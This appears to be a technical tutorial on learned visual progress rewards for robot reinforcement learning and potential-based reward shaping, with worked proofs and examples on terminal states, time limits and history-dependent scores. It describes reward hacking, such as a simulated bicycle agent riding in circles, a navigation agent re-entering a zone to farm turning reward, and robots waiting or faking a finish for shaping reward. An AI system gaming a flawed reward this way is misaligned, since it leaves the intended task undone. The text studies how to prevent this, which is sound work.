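# Anchoring learned visual rewards to task success: sparse success signals and potential-based shaping

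## Success signals, progress estimates from video, and ways to combine them

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. In robotics, the agent is the program that controls the robot, and the designer decides what earns reward. The designer can reward only the finished task or reward progress toward it. Researchers now train models to estimate this progress from ordinary video so that they don't have to write a new formula for every task.

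The designer wants the robot to complete the task, but an untrained robot almost never does. A progress estimate gives the robot feedback at every step, but the estimate can be wrong, and a robot that learns to maximise it may exploit its errors. Much of the work on learned visual rewards therefore concerns how to add the estimate so that it speeds up learning while actual completion still determines which behaviour is best.

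### The basic terms in one task

One example task is for a robot arm to pick up a peg and push it into a hole in the side of a block. The *state* is the situation at one moment: the angles and speeds of the joints and the positions of the peg and the hole. An *action* is a command for the next fraction of a second, such as "move the gripper a centimetre to the left". The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. Today it is usually a neural network that takes in camera images or measurements and outputs commands.

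An episode is one attempt at the task. It can end in a *terminal state*, where the task itself ends (here, the peg sits in the hole), or a time limit can cut it off. The *sparse success reward* is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. The *success detector* decides whether the robot has completed the task. It can be the simulator's record of where the peg is, a sensor in the hole, a person watching, or a learned classifier.

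The agent tries to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1, often close to 1. With γ = 0.99, inserting a peg at step 50 gives a return of about 0.61, while inserting it at step 100 gives about 0.37, so faster insertion earns a higher return. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return.

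Many algorithms also train a *critic*, a learned estimate of future return. After each step from state s to the next state s′, the algorithm moves the critic's value for s towards r + γV(s′), the reward received plus the discounted value of s′. These updates spread value backwards from the hole to the approach and then to the grasp. The algorithm then shifts the policy towards actions with high estimated value. Because robot time is limited, the algorithm often keeps past steps in a *replay buffer* and trains on them repeatedly.

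### Why success alone is hard to learn from

At the start of training, the arm moves more or less at random, and every episode returns exactly 0 until the peg first goes in by chance. An attempt that carries the peg to the rim of the hole gets the same return as one that waves the gripper in the air. A critic trained on this data predicts zero everywhere, so training doesn't favour any action over another. If chance success comes once in a thousand attempts, the robot needs a thousand attempts on average to get its first reward, and there is about a 37 per cent chance that a thousand attempts will include no success.

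Even after its first success, the learner still has to work out which of its many actions deserved the credit. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish popular article on teaching a computer to ride a bicycle, describes the same problem with a penalty. Her simulated agent turns the handlebars back and forth, receives a penalty because the bicycle has fallen over, and has to work out which turn was to blame. It fell about 500 times on average before it could balance, and she attributed the slowness partly to such limited feedback. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the term "reward horizon" for, roughly, the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback on them. The horizon is as long as the task when all the information arrives at the end.

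Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, encountered the problem in a simulated kitchen where a robot arm had to move household objects into set positions. Given only the true success reward, their learner solved none of the 12 tasks. It made no progress even when they replaced the camera images with the exact state, so poor vision was not the obstacle. With a dense reward computed from images, the same learning algorithm succeeded about 40 per cent of the time.

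Still, designers are reluctant to give up the sparse reward because, as Randløv points out, the person who sets the task need only specify which states are good and which to avoid, without knowing how to reach the good ones. But Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that a success signal at the end cannot distinguish behaviour that advances the task from behaviour that changes nothing or undoes earlier work.

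### How a model learns progress from video

A *progress estimate* is a learned model's score, usually from 0 to 1, of how far a task has advanced. Video is attractive training data for such a model because people have already recorded themselves doing an enormous number of tasks. These recordings contain no robot actions or rewards, but their frames are ordered in time, and both models described here get their training signal from that order.

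Ma and colleagues call their method VIP, for Value-Implicit Pre-training. It learns from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of everyday activities. The training procedure picks a stretch of video and treats its first frame as the start and its last frame as the goal. It assigns a reward of −1 to every frame before the goal and 0 to the goal. Under this reward, the value of a frame depends only on the discounted number of steps left to the goal. Ma and colleagues derive a training objective that doesn't require actions, which the videos don't record.

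VIP computes this value directly from its image encoder φ, without a separate value network. The encoder turns each frame into a vector, and the value is the negative distance between two vectors, −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖, where o is the current image and g the goal image. Training pulls the vectors for the first frame and the goal frame together. It also pushes the distances to the goal at neighbouring frames towards the one-step relation that a count of remaining steps must satisfy, which spreads the frames in between along a fairly smooth path. Ma and colleagues then freeze the encoder. To set a robot a new task, the user supplies a picture of the finished result, and a shrinking distance to that picture counts as progress.

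Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROGRESSOR*, train a model on progress more directly. Their network receives three frames from a video of a successful performance: an initial frame i, a current frame j and a goal frame g. The label is simply the relative position of the current frame,

|j − i| / |g − i|.

If the initial frame is frame 0, the current frame is frame 30 and the goal frame is frame 120, the label is 0.25. Because real video contains camera motion and repeated movements, the network outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, with a large variance indicating an uncertain estimate. The reward is the mean minus a penalty for uncertainty. For their real-robot work, Ayalew and colleagues trained the network on about 1.29 million frames of EPIC-KITCHENS, first-person footage of people in their kitchens, and mixed in frames from unrelated videos with the label −1.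 For each simulated task, including sideways peg insertion, they used 100 successful runs of a ready-made expert controller.

Videos of success contain little that resembles an untrained robot's flailing, so the network's scores on such images may be meaningless. Ayalew and colleagues address this with a method they call push-back. While the robot learns, they keep training the network on the expert videos and also train it to lower its estimate on the robot's own frames to 0.9 times the current value. This clearly helped on harder tasks such as opening a door. On a simple reaching task, the return declined during training, and they suspect that push-back had begun to penalise behaviour that already looked expert. With push-back, the score of a given image can change during training, whereas VIP's encoder stays fixed.

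### What the models put out

PROGRESSOR and VIP both assign a number to the current situation, given a goal. Zhang and colleagues describe this absolute score as the most common form of output. Its drawback is calibration, since 0.8 from one model need not mean the same as 0.8 from another, and VIP's distances have no natural scale from 0 to 1.

Other models compare the frames before and after an action and predict the change in progress, which is positive if the action moved the task forward and negative if it set the task back. This suits reinforcement learning because the predicted change can serve directly as the reward for a step. But recovering total progress requires adding up the changes, and their errors accumulate.

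A model can also rank frames or whole attempts against each other. Rankings are easier to supervise than calibrated numbers, but a learner needs a number, so someone has to fit a score that reproduces the comparisons. Shaping needs a value for each state, which an absolute score provides directly, while changes and rankings have to be converted first.

Outputs that look alike can also differ in meaning. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) sorted 114 methods by what their outputs represent, and found that success probabilities, percentages of completion, preferences and expected returns were all called rewards.

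### Frame order as a stand-in for achievement

Nobody labelled the kitchen videos with how much of the task was done at each moment, so the training labels are based on time, which is only loosely tied to achievement. Suppose that in a successful video of 200 frames, the arm hesitates in front of the hole for 50 frames. The label rises by 0.25 during the pause, although the peg has not moved. The decisive push into the hole may last five frames and raise the label by 0.025. Ayalew and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes linear progress and does not suit tasks in which the same views recur.

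In manipulation, similar views often recur at different stages of a task. Zhang and colleagues note that when a robot has to put away several objects, the first and second grasps may look nearly identical. Backward steps are also hard to score. A robot that withdraws its gripper to get a better hold moves away from the goal image but improves its chances of success. According to Liang and colleagues, a score based on distance can fall during this withdrawal, and a score trained on time can rise whether or not the withdrawal helped.

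The usual check on such models misses this weakness because it tests whether later frames of a successful video score higher than earlier ones, and any score that rises over time will pass. Testing whether a model follows the task requires videos in which the work stalls, fails or is undone. Some developers create them by cutting successful videos short, reversing them or pairing them with the wrong instruction. Liang and colleagues instead used real executions and found that, across the 27 models they tested, the step-by-step scores followed the course of an execution more closely than they followed the actual state of the task.

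### Four ways to use the estimate

R is the sparse success reward on a step from s to s′, and Φ(s) is the progress estimate in state s. The table lists four rewards that a designer can build from them. The last column gives the value of each reward for a step that raises the estimate from 0.40 to 0.45 but does not complete the task, with γ = 0.99 and a weight w of 0.1.

| Use of the estimate | Reward for the step | Example |
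|---|---|---|
| Replace the task reward | Φ(s′) | 0.45 |
| Add the estimate with a weight | R + wΦ(s′) | 0.045 |
| Add its plain step-to-step change | R + Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0.05 |
| Use it as a potential | R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0.0455 |

Every formula in the table that keeps R adds an *auxiliary reward*, the general term for a dense reward added to the sparse one. Ayalew and colleagues replaced R in their simulated experiments, where the robot learned only from PROGRESSOR's output, including the uncertainty penalty. Ma and colleagues also dropped R, but they used the plain change in VIP's score as the reward.

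The last row is *potential-based shaping*, where a *potential* is a number assigned to each state. The shaping term differs from the plain change only by the factor γ. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that, under stated conditions, adding a term of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, which is called *policy invariance*. They also traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lack this form.

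### The bicycle that circled

The best known of those failures comes from the bicycle experiment in Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to learn to stay upright and ride to a goal at the same time. To speed up learning, they rewarded it for moving closer to the goal but did not penalize it for moving away. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) recounts that the agent learned to ride in circles, collecting reward without ever reaching the goal.

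Circling can be the better policy under such a reward. In an invented example with γ = 0.99, each step towards the goal earns 0.1, each step away earns 0, and arrival earns 1 and ends the episode. A straight ride of 30 steps gives a return of about 3.35. A circle of 20 steps, ten towards the goal and then ten away, gives about 5.25 if repeated forever, so a learner that prefers circling is correct under this reward.

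Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward through behaviour that does not achieve the intended task. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) objects that the term is unfair to an agent that correctly optimises a flawed objective. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards, which need to be replaced, from bugs or gaps in the environment that the agent exploits, which need to be repaired. The bicycle example involves a flawed reward, as does a robot that finds a camera view from which its progress model overestimates progress.

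The same pattern appears in work with modern networks. *OVRL-V2* (2023) describes a navigation agent that had to find the place shown in a photograph and received a reward for turning towards the goal, but only within a certain radius of it. The agent entered the radius facing the wrong way and turned towards the goal for reward. It then left, turned around outside without penalty, and came back in to do the same again. *OVRL-V2* attributes this behaviour to a turning reward that was not a difference of potentials.

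In both of those cases, a person wrote the faulty rule and could read it afterwards. A learned visual reward is a network, so its faults are harder to see and may surface only when something searches for high scores. Ma and colleagues ran such a search in a simulated kitchen, using a planner that tried many action sequences and favoured those with the highest visual reward. When the planner tried more sequences at each step, its success rate with VIP's reward rose to 44 per cent. With rewards from older image encoders, the success rate often fell, because the stronger search was better at finding high scores unrelated to the task.

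## The policy invariance theorem, proved and worked through by hand

The theorem of Ng and colleagues holds for any fixed potential, even one from a badly mistaken progress model. Errors like those that Ma and colleagues' planner found can still mislead a learner for a long time, but they cannot change which policy is best if the model's estimate enters the reward as a potential and the theorem's conditions hold. In ordinary robot code, the condition that fails most often is the one about how episodes end.

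### The statement

A task, in the theorem's sense, consists of states, actions, a reward R, a discount factor γ and the *dynamics*, meaning the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Researchers call this a Markov decision process. Take any such task that runs on indefinitely with γ below 1, choose any function Φ that gives each state a number within some finite range, and replace R with

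R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The new task has the same optimal policies as the old one, whatever the dynamics. Conversely, an added term of any other form changes the optimal policies under some dynamics.

A version of the result predates its use in robot learning. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping*, updated in 2025, credit a similar theorem to Porteus, who called it a "transformation method" in 1975.

### A robot that can wait or push

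Suppose the robot arm holds the peg just above the hole, and the progress estimate is 0.9. The robot can wait, which changes nothing, or push, which takes one step and ends the episode. With probability q, the peg goes in, the robot earns a reward of 1, and the estimate rises to 1. Otherwise, the peg falls to the floor, the robot earns nothing, and the estimate drops to 0. The discount factor is 0.99.

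Under the sparse reward alone, waiting forever returns 0 and pushing returns q, so the robot should push for any q above 0. Putting the push off only multiplies its value by 0.99 for each step of delay. (If a dropped peg does damage, that cost belongs in R, and the designer here has decided that it doesn't matter.)

Now the designer adds the raw estimate with a weight w. Waiting earns 0.9w at every step, for a total of 0.9w / (1 − 0.99) = 90w if the wait never ends. Pushing returns q(1 + w), because a successful push earns the final estimate of 1 only once. Even if the push is certain to succeed, waiting is better when 90w > 1 + w, that is, when w exceeds 1/89, or about 0.011. Even with a weight of 0.1, waiting returns 9 and a guaranteed insertion returns 1.1.

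The progress model is correct in this calculation, since the peg is nine tenths of the way there. The problem is that the designer rewards the robot for being in a good position, and the reward continues for as long as the robot stays there. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, call this kind of failure a "semantic trap" and give it as their reason for using policy-invariant shaping with their own learned progress model.

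### The telescoping sum

Write s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on for the states the robot passes through. The discounted total of the shaping terms is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of s₁ appears twice, as γΦ(s₁) when the robot arrives and as −γΦ(s₁) when it leaves, and the two cancel. The same happens to s₂ and to every later state except the last. After n steps, what remains is

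γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

As n grows, γⁿ shrinks to zero, and since Φ is bounded, the first term vanishes. The total shaping reward over an endless run is therefore exactly −Φ(s₀), whichever states the robot visits. The robot cannot influence s₀, so it cannot raise this total.

If the robot waits, the shaping reward at each step is 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009. Over an infinite wait, the discounted sum is −0.009 / 0.01 = −0.9, which is −Φ(s₀), as expected. Pushing ends the episode, and the potential after the end has to be 0, for reasons derived later. The shaping reward for pushing is therefore 0.99 × 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, and the expected return is q − 0.9. This is higher than the return from waiting for any q above 0, so the robot should push, as it should under the sparse reward.

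The 0.9 appears in both returns, so it cancels from the comparison. If the model had scored the same position at 0.2, the returns would have been −0.2 and q − 0.2, which still differ by q. In this sense, the guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the estimate.

The sum also shows that shaping gives the bicycle rider no reason to circle. A rider who circles forever and one who goes straight to the goal both collect −Φ(s₀) in shaping, but only the second also receives the discounted reward for arriving. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects a common overstatement on this point. Single steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise their discounted total by looping.

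### The whole ranking survives

The dynamics may be random, so one policy can produce many different runs. Since the shaping total is −Φ(s₀) on every run, it is also −Φ(s₀) on average. Writing J(π) for the expected sparse return of a policy π from s₀, and J′(π) for its expected shaped return,

J′(π) = J(π) − Φ(s₀).

Shaping subtracts the same constant from every policy's expected return, so the ranking of the policies and the gaps between their returns don't change. If each episode starts in a randomly chosen state, the constant is the average of Φ over the starting states, which also doesn't depend on the policy.

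This result is stronger than the usual statement of the theorem, which covers only optimal policies. It is also more useful in practice, because a neural network trained for a few hours on a robot rarely reaches the optimum. If its policy's shaped return is 0.05 below the best possible, its sparse return is also 0.05 below the best possible.

A related identity holds at each decision. For a given policy, let Q(s,a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and let V(s) be the expected return from s when the policy also picks the first action. By definition,

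Q(s,a) = E[R + γV(s′)],

where E is the average over possible next states. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the original equation again, with the shaped reward in place of R, Q − Φ in place of Q and V − Φ in place of V. For a given policy and reward with γ below 1, only one set of values satisfies such an equation, so the shaped values must be

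Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s).

Ng and colleagues carry out this step for the optimal values, which use a maximum over actions in place of the policy's choice, and note that the identity holds for every policy. Φ(s) does not depend on the action, so shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action available in a state. In the peg example, pushing is worth q more than waiting both before and after shaping.

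### Which quantities shaping leaves alone

Engineers use a shaped reward for more than finding the best policy. They also plot returns, compare recorded episodes and train policies that deliberately keep some randomness. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows, for different changes to a reward, which objects computed from it stay the same. The table combines the paper's results for potential-based shaping with the identities above.

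| Quantity | Effect of potential-based shaping |
|---|---|
| Set of optimal policies | None |
| Ranking of policies from a given start | None |
| Advantage of one action over another in the same state | None |
| Policies that choose actions at random, favouring better ones | None, for the two standard kinds |
| Values of states and actions | Lower by Φ(s) |
| Return of a complete run | Lower by Φ(s₀) |
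| Ranking of complete runs from different starts | Can change, unless Φ is equal at all starts |
| Ranking of partial runs | Can change |

Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping leaves the action probabilities of the two standard kinds of random policy unchanged. *Boltzmann-rational* policies pick each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its advantage, and *maximum causal entropy* policies maximise return plus a bonus for randomness. The result matters for robotics because many popular learning algorithms there include this bonus.

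The lower half of the table shows how plots of shaped returns can mislead. Suppose one episode starts with the peg at the hole, at progress 0.9, and the push fails. Another starts with the peg on the table, at progress 0, and the robot never moves. Neither episode completes the task, but their shaped returns are −0.9 and 0. If starting positions vary, a plot of shaped returns will therefore show differences unrelated to completion. Short clips are even more misleading, because a clip that ends at high progress scores well whether or not the robot goes on to finish.

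Skalse and colleagues leave open exactly which transformations preserve the full ranking of policies. The telescoping sum shows that potential-based shaping is one of them, but it doesn't rule out others.

### No other form is safe for every environment

The converse is that if an added reward F(s,a,s′) does not equal γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any Φ, then there is some environment and some task reward R for which adding F changes the set of optimal policies. Bahrpeyma notes that people sometimes take this to mean that every useful shaping reward must come from a potential, which is a stronger claim than the converse supports.

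The reasoning behind it fits into a few lines. Suppose two endless paths lead out of the same state, and F pays more in total along path A than along path B, by an amount d. Build an environment in which the robot chooses between the two, and let R pay d/2 more along B. The robot should take B under R, but under R + F it should take A. So a term that is safe everywhere must pay the same total along every path out of a given state. Call that total −Φ(s). A path out of s consists of one step to s′ and then a path out of s′, which gives

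−Φ(s) = F(s,a,s′) − γΦ(s′),

and therefore F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The potential form was the only one left.

The argument depends on the freedom to build the environment. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) point out that the 1999 version allows a jump from any state to any other, as if a gripper could be at one end of the table in one frame and at the other end in the next. They show that ruling out such impossible transitions in advance usually doesn't make any other terms safe. Their version needs only one condition on the transitions that remain. Wherever a state can lead to two different next states, it must be possible that different actions lead to them, so that the robot might control which one occurs. Under that condition, terms built from potentials with a finite range are still the only safe additions.

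A shaping term that fails in other environments may do no harm in the one known environment a designer is working with. In the peg example, raw progress with a weight of 0.005 is harmless when the push succeeds nine times in ten, since pushing returns about 0.90 and waiting 0.45. If a slightly tighter hole lowers the success probability q to 0.4, pushing returns about 0.40 and waiting becomes the better choice. Any positive weight fails for some q, which is part of the dynamics and which the designer seldom knows before training.

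Skalse and colleagues give the exact test for one fixed environment. A new reward R₂ keeps the optimal policies of the old one if there is a function Ψ such that

E[R₂ + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. To apply the test, the designer must already know which actions are optimal, and a designer who knew that would hardly need reinforcement learning. The attraction of the potential form is that a designer can check it by reading the reward formula, without knowing anything about the environment.

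### What is left over when an episode ends

The telescoping sum left two terms after n steps, γⁿΦ(sₙ) and −Φ(s₀), and the first disappeared only because the run went on forever. Robot episodes stop. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the shaped return of a run that ends after n steps as

shaped return = original return + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The robot's actions affect where and when the run ends, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) can change the ranking of policies. His counterexample has one choice between two endings. The first earns no reward and has a potential of 1000, and the second earns a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first contributes 1000γ to the return and the second contributes 100 + 10γ, so the first ranks higher whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10.

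A learned progress model can easily create the same situation. Suppose the robot has a third option, laying the peg across the hole and letting go, which also ends the episode. The success detector correctly gives no reward, but the progress model gives a score of 0.95 because the peg is at the hole and the gripper is open. If the code uses the model's scores for final states, this false finish returns 0.99 × 0.95 − 0.9, or about 0.04. A push returns 1.99q − 0.9, so the false finish has the higher return unless q exceeds about 0.47.

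Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to 0 at the state where a run stops. The leftover term is then 0 for every run, so the shaped and unshaped returns again differ only by the constant −Φ(s₀). The false finish returns −0.9, the same as waiting, and the push returns q − 0.9.

Under this rule, a robot that has reached a potential of 0.9 receives only 1 + 0 − 0.9 = 0.1 when it succeeds. A push that fails from the same potential receives −0.9, so the difference between success and failure is still 1. Subtracting the 0.9 cancels the shaping reward that the robot collected on the way up, and Grześ explains that the guarantee depends on this cancellation.

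The original theorem did not need the rule because of how it represents the end of a task. Mathematicians usually model a finished task as a state that leads only to itself, forever. In such a state the shaping term is γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ) at every step, and the discounted total of those terms from step n onwards is −γⁿΦ(sₙ), which is exactly the missing correction. Real code stops the episode and never adds those later terms, and setting the final potential to 0 makes up for them all at once. *Reward Shaping* builds an equivalent correction into its version of the theorem for tasks of fixed length by subtracting the final potential from the final reward. Skalse and colleagues include the rule in their definition of a potential. Bahrpeyma credits it to Grześ and distinguishes it from the 1999 theorem.

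Two plausible alternatives fail. The first is to leave out the shaping term on the last step. Grześ once suggested this but withdrew it in the 2017 paper, because it moves the distortion back to the state before the ending. In the peg example, a push would return q and waiting would return −0.9, so even a push that never succeeds would beat waiting by 0.9. The second is to give every ending the same potential, say 1. Grześ shows that this is harmless when there is no discounting and every run reaches an ending. With γ = 0.99, the leftover term becomes γⁿ, which is larger the sooner the episode stops. A push that never succeeds would return 0.99 − 0.9 = 0.09, against −0.9 for waiting, so the robot would have a reason to end episodes as fast as it can.

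### Time limits

A robot can wait forever in theory, but in the laboratory a timer stops the episode. The implementation must treat that timeout as either a true terminal state or a truncation of an episode that would otherwise have continued.

Suppose the limit is 100 steps. The code treats it as an ending, so that no reward follows, but computes the last shaping term from the model's score as usual. Waiting then returns

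0.99¹⁰⁰ × 0.9 − 0.9 ≈ 0.33 − 0.9 = −0.57.

A push, with its final potential correctly set to 0, returns q − 0.9. Waiting returns more whenever q is below about 0.33, even though every line of the shaping code matches the formula in the theorem. The bias grows as time runs out, and the threshold rises to about 0.54 with 50 steps left and 0.89 on the last step. The mistake is harder to notice in longer episodes, since a limit of 1,000 steps lowers the threshold at the start to about 0.00004. It is most harmful on real robots, where episodes are often short because every step takes real time.

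Grześ's remedy covers this case by treating the state where an episode ends as terminal for that episode, whatever ended it, and setting its potential to 0. The same state keeps its normal potential in other episodes when the robot passes through it.

The other repair changes the critic's update and leaves the potential alone. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish two kinds of time limit. The limit may be part of the task, as when a peg must be in place before the conveyor moves on. A timeout is then a real ending, and the critic's target is just the last reward r. Or the limit may only be a convenience in training, used to reset the scene so that the robot sees more variety. The task would then have continued without the limit, so the target should be r + γV(s′), as at any other step. Using the critic's own estimate of future return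 in its target is called *bootstrapping*, and Pardo and colleagues propose bootstrapping at timeouts of this second kind but not at real endings.

It is easy to combine the repairs with the shaping term incorrectly. The table gives the critic's target for the last waiting step before the limit, where the shaped value of continuing to wait is V′(s′) = −0.9. The correct target is −0.9.

| Potential at the limit | Bootstraps through the limit? | Target |
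|---|---|---|
| Keeps 0.9 | No | −0.009 |
| Set to 0 | No | −0.9 |
| Keeps 0.9 | Yes | −0.009 − 0.891 = −0.9 |
| Set to 0 | Yes | −0.9 − 0.891 = −1.791 |

Either repair works alone. Bootstrapping works because the shaped value V′ already contains −Φ(s′), which cancels the potential left over from the last step. But applying both repairs subtracts the potential twice. A robot that times out at progress 0.9 then loses far more than one that times out at 0.1, so the learner has an incentive to avoid high progress near the time limit.

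Setting the potential to 0 is exact from the first episode, while bootstrapping is only as accurate as the critic. A new critic whose outputs are all close to 0 gives a target of about −0.009, the same as in the faulty first row, until it learns the value of waiting.

The two ways of handling a time limit also lead to different behaviour, because they represent different tasks. Pardo and colleagues show this with a simulated one-legged hopper. An agent that had a fixed time to travel as far as possible, and could see the clock, learned to throw itself forward at the end. An agent that bootstrapped through the limit trained on episodes of only 200 steps and learned to keep hopping for at least a million. In another test, a driver stuck behind a queue of cars could stay in line or overtake, which was faster but carried a 10 per cent risk of a crash. The agent that knew the remaining time adapted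 the risks it took to the time and distance left. For the peg, whether a hurried push in the last second is good behaviour depends on whether the deadline exists outside the laboratory.

If the deadline is real, the remaining time must be an input to the policy. A camera image doesn't show it, so a critic that isn't given the time receives different targets for identical images, depending on whether the timer ran out. Setting the potential to 0 at the deadline doesn't widen the gap between these targets, which is γV(s′), as it is under the sparse reward alone.

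### What the plain change in progress adds

The plain change in progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), gives the waiting robot exactly 0 per step, which seems fair. A successful push earns 1 + (1 − 0.9) = 1.1 and a failed one earns 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, so the expected return is

1.1q − 0.9(1 − q) = 2q − 0.9.

The robot should therefore push only if q is above 0.45. At q = 0.4, it should hold the peg over the hole forever, although the sparse reward favours pushing.

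A line of algebra shows what went wrong:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracket is the harmless shaping term. The rest is raw progress with a weight of 1 − γ. Over an endless run, the discounted total of the plain change is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …].

So a designer who adds the plain change in effect adds the raw estimate with a weight of 0.01, which rewards the robot for staying where progress is high. Compared with proper shaping, the waiting robot gains (1 − γ) × 0.9 / (1 − γ) = 0.9, because the discount factor cancels. Moving γ closer to 1 makes the bonus at each step smaller but makes it count for proportionally longer, so the threshold stays at 0.45. According to Grześ, this term keeps the optimal policies only if the designer tailors it to the transition probabilities of the particular environment.

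The rule that sets the final potential to 0 must be used together with the factor γ, and applying it alone makes matters worse here. A successful push then earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and a failed one still earns −0.9, for an expected return of q − 0.9. Waiting still earns 0, so the threshold on q above which pushing is better rises from 0.45 to 0.9.

The plain change, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), is better suited to training on the score alone when the task is to match a picture of the goal. When Ma and colleagues trained this way on VIP's score, only the term with 1 − γ distinguished one policy from another on an endless run. That term favours reaching a high score soon and staying there, which is a sensible aim for this task. Had they used γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) without R, every policy would have had the same return, −Φ(s₀). With potential-based shaping, the ranking of policies comes entirely from R, which in robot learning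 means from the success detector.

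## Where learned video potentials depart from the theorem's assumptions

The proof assumes that the potential is a fixed function of the state and that the learner receives the shaping term exactly as the formula gives it. VIP's frozen encoder meets the first assumption because it scores one frame at a time and never changes. Many progress models violate it because they read a stretch of video, compare pairs of images or keep learning while the robot learns. Ordinary training code often violates the second assumption by clipping or rescaling rewards before the learner receives them.

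In each case, the guarantee depends on whether the reward added when the robot enters a state still cancels the reward subtracted when it leaves. Both must be computed from the same potential value for that state, and the learner must use the same discount factor as the shaping term.

### Scores that depend on earlier frames

A single frame often can't show how far a task has advanced, as when a robot's first and second grasps look alike. Zhang and colleagues describe two common remedies for models that must work during the task. The model reads either the whole recording so far or a short recent window. Its score then depends on earlier states as well as the current one.

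A learned video potential can depend on past frames without changing which policies are optimal. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) studies curiosity bonuses, which depend on what an agent has seen before. It shows that Grześ's formula for episodes that end also holds for a potential Φₜ computed from any variables at step t. With the final potential set to 0, shaping therefore changes the return from step t onwards only by −Φₜ. A score computed from past frames is already fixed when the robot chooses an action, so the action can't affect it.

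A critic that receives only the current image cannot fit the shaped values when the potential also depends on earlier frames. Suppose the progress model assigns 0.9 when the peg is above the hole after a smooth approach and 0.7 after a fumble, while a push succeeds with the same probability q in both cases. The correct shaped values are q − 0.9 and q − 0.7. The critic gets both targets for the same image and, if the two cases are equally common, its prediction settles near q − 0.8.

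The smooth approach receives 0.99 × 0.9 on arrival and the fumbled one receives 0.99 × 0.7, but the critic then subtracts the same 0.8 from both. The smooth approach therefore scores 0.198 higher, although both leave the peg in the same place. Training will favour it even if it is slower or more likely to fail. An algorithm that sums the rewards over the whole episode avoids this error because it includes the exact amount subtracted when the robot leaves that state.

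The usual fix is to give the policy and the critic the same frames as the progress model. If the current image already shows everything relevant to the task, it is enough to give the critic the current score as an extra input, because the correct value is V(s) − Φₜ. Bahrpeyma cautions that when a potential depends on the full history and no shorter summary is enough, the guarantee holds for a problem whose states are whole histories, and standard convergence results for ordinary states do not automatically apply.

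### Scores that use later frames

Some models score a recording only after the episode has ended, which is useful for ranking attempts or labelling old data. Forbes and colleagues exclude such scores from their proof by requiring the added reward to be "future-agnostic", meaning it does not depend on actions the agent has yet to take.

Smoothing can break this rule by accident. Suppose a designer smooths a noisy score by averaging each frame with the next one. At progress 0.5, the robot can advance to 0.6 or stay where it is. The current frame's smoothed score is 0.55 if it advances and 0.50 if it stays. Shaping subtracts this score from the return from that point on, so the robot loses 0.05 more by advancing. The reward for the previous step was higher by nearly the same amount, but the learner credits that reward to the previous action.

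A potential that depends on the action the robot is about to take causes the same problem. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the correction: the agent must add the potential back when it compares actions, choosing the one with the highest Q′(s,a) + Φ(s,a). The robot can't do this with a score that needs later frames, because those frames don't exist yet. Averaging each frame's score with the previous frame's steadies the score without the bias, although the critic then needs the smoothed score as an input.

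### Comparisons that do not add up

Models that predict the change between two images can make predictions that no potential function could produce. Suppose a model predicts +0.3 when the peg moves from the table to the rim of the hole, +0.2 from the rim to directly above the hole, and −0.4 from there back to the table. These changes add up to +0.1. A potential function assigns one fixed number to each position, so the differences in its values always sum to zero around a loop. If the designer adds the raw predictions to the reward, a robot that circles forever collects a return of about 3.6 with γ = 0.99, whereas inserting the peg earns at most 1.

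Real models can be much less consistent than this. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) asked a vision-language model, Ovis2, which of two images was closer to the goal, presenting every pair in both orders. On four simulated tasks, the model chose the second image in 81 to 94 per cent of 10,000 comparisons. If a designer showed such a model the images before and after each action and rewarded the agent whenever the model chose the second, a movement and its reversal would usually both count as progress.

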